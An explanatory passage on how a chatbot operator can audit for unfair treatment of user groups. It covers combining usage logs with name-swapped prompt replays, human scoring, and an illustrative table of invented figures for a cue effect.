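An operator that suspects unfair treatment can combine the methods, starting with its usage log. The log shows which tasks people bring, how often each group brings them, and how often the model has a name or another cue to the user's identity when it answers. Automated summaries of clusters of similar chats can supply much of this information without anyone reading the chats. The operator then chooses tasks where a poor answer could do serious harm or where answers to similar requests already differ between groups. It should also keep a random sample of everything else, because some of the worst effects may be in tasks nobody thought to check.

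The operator then replays the chosen prompts under several names per group, with repeated runs under the same name to measure how much responses vary by chance. Some prompts will contradict the new name, as when a user who mentions her pregnancy becomes John. The operator can edit or drop these, but should report how many, since dropping them removes some of the requests that matter most to one group. It is also worth replaying a sample with users' real histories attached, and with a cue other than the name, because different cues for the same group often produce different results.

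People should score at least some of the answers, preferably people similar to the users. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested whether four models could predict which parts of a personalised research report real users had disliked. Each disliked item came with two that the same user had liked, so always guessing "liked" would be right two thirds of the time. None did significantly better than that.

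Replay measures the cue effect for each task, but estimating how many people it affects requires going back to the log. The invented figures below cover one month in which women send a chatbot a million requests. Here, the cue effect is the increase in poor answers when the conversation includes a woman's name.

| Task | Women's requests | Model has a name | Cue effect | Extra poor answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
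| Career advice | 50,000 | 60% | 2 points | 600 |
| Stories | 20,000 | 20% | 4 points | 160 |
| Everything else | 930,000 | 10% | 0.1 points | 93 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | | 853 |

Story writing has the largest cue effect, but career advice accounts for most of the extra poor answers, because women ask for it more often and people tend to give their names when they want help with a CV. If the operator put a name on every replayed prompt and didn't adjust for how often users give one, it would estimate 2,730 extra poor answers, more than three times too many. The last row is the least certain, because an effect of 0.1 points is hard to tell from zero. If the true effect were 0.5 points, that row would rise to 465. The operator may therefore need to replay far more ordinary requests than requests of the kinds it was worried about.

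OpenAI already uses logs in a similar way for other risks. In the GPT-5.5 system card, it estimates how often the model would produce disallowed content, using a sample of de-identified traffic that resembles real use. An outside researcher can replay conversations from a public collection such as WildChat, but the estimate of how many people are affected would then apply to WildChat's users, who are unusual.

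With both the log and the replay, the operator can also divide the observed gap more cleanly than with the log alone. Suppose the model sees a group A name whenever someone from group A writes, and a group B name whenever someone from group B does. Then

observed gap = average over B's requests of [Y(x, name b) − Y(x, name a)] + [average of Y(x, name a) over B's requests − average of Y(x, name a) over A's requests]

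The first part is the cue effect on the requests that B's members actually send. The second is the gap that would remain if the model saw the same name on every request. For the second invented chatbot, replaying the women's requests under men's names would raise their rate of good answers from 79% to 84%, which reveals the 5-point penalty directly. The operator doesn't have to sort the requests into categories to get this result, and so avoids the problem of categories that are too broad or too small.

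The second part, which still needs explaining, includes the choice of subject, dialect, spelling, the amount of detail and anything the model remembers from earlier chats. The operator can test some of these by replaying the same requests in standard English or without the history. If women's health questions get better answers without the history, the operator has found a problem that changing the name would not have revealed. After a fix, the operator should rerun the old prompts to see whether the effect has shrunk. It should also draw a new sample from the log, because the users and their questions will have changed.
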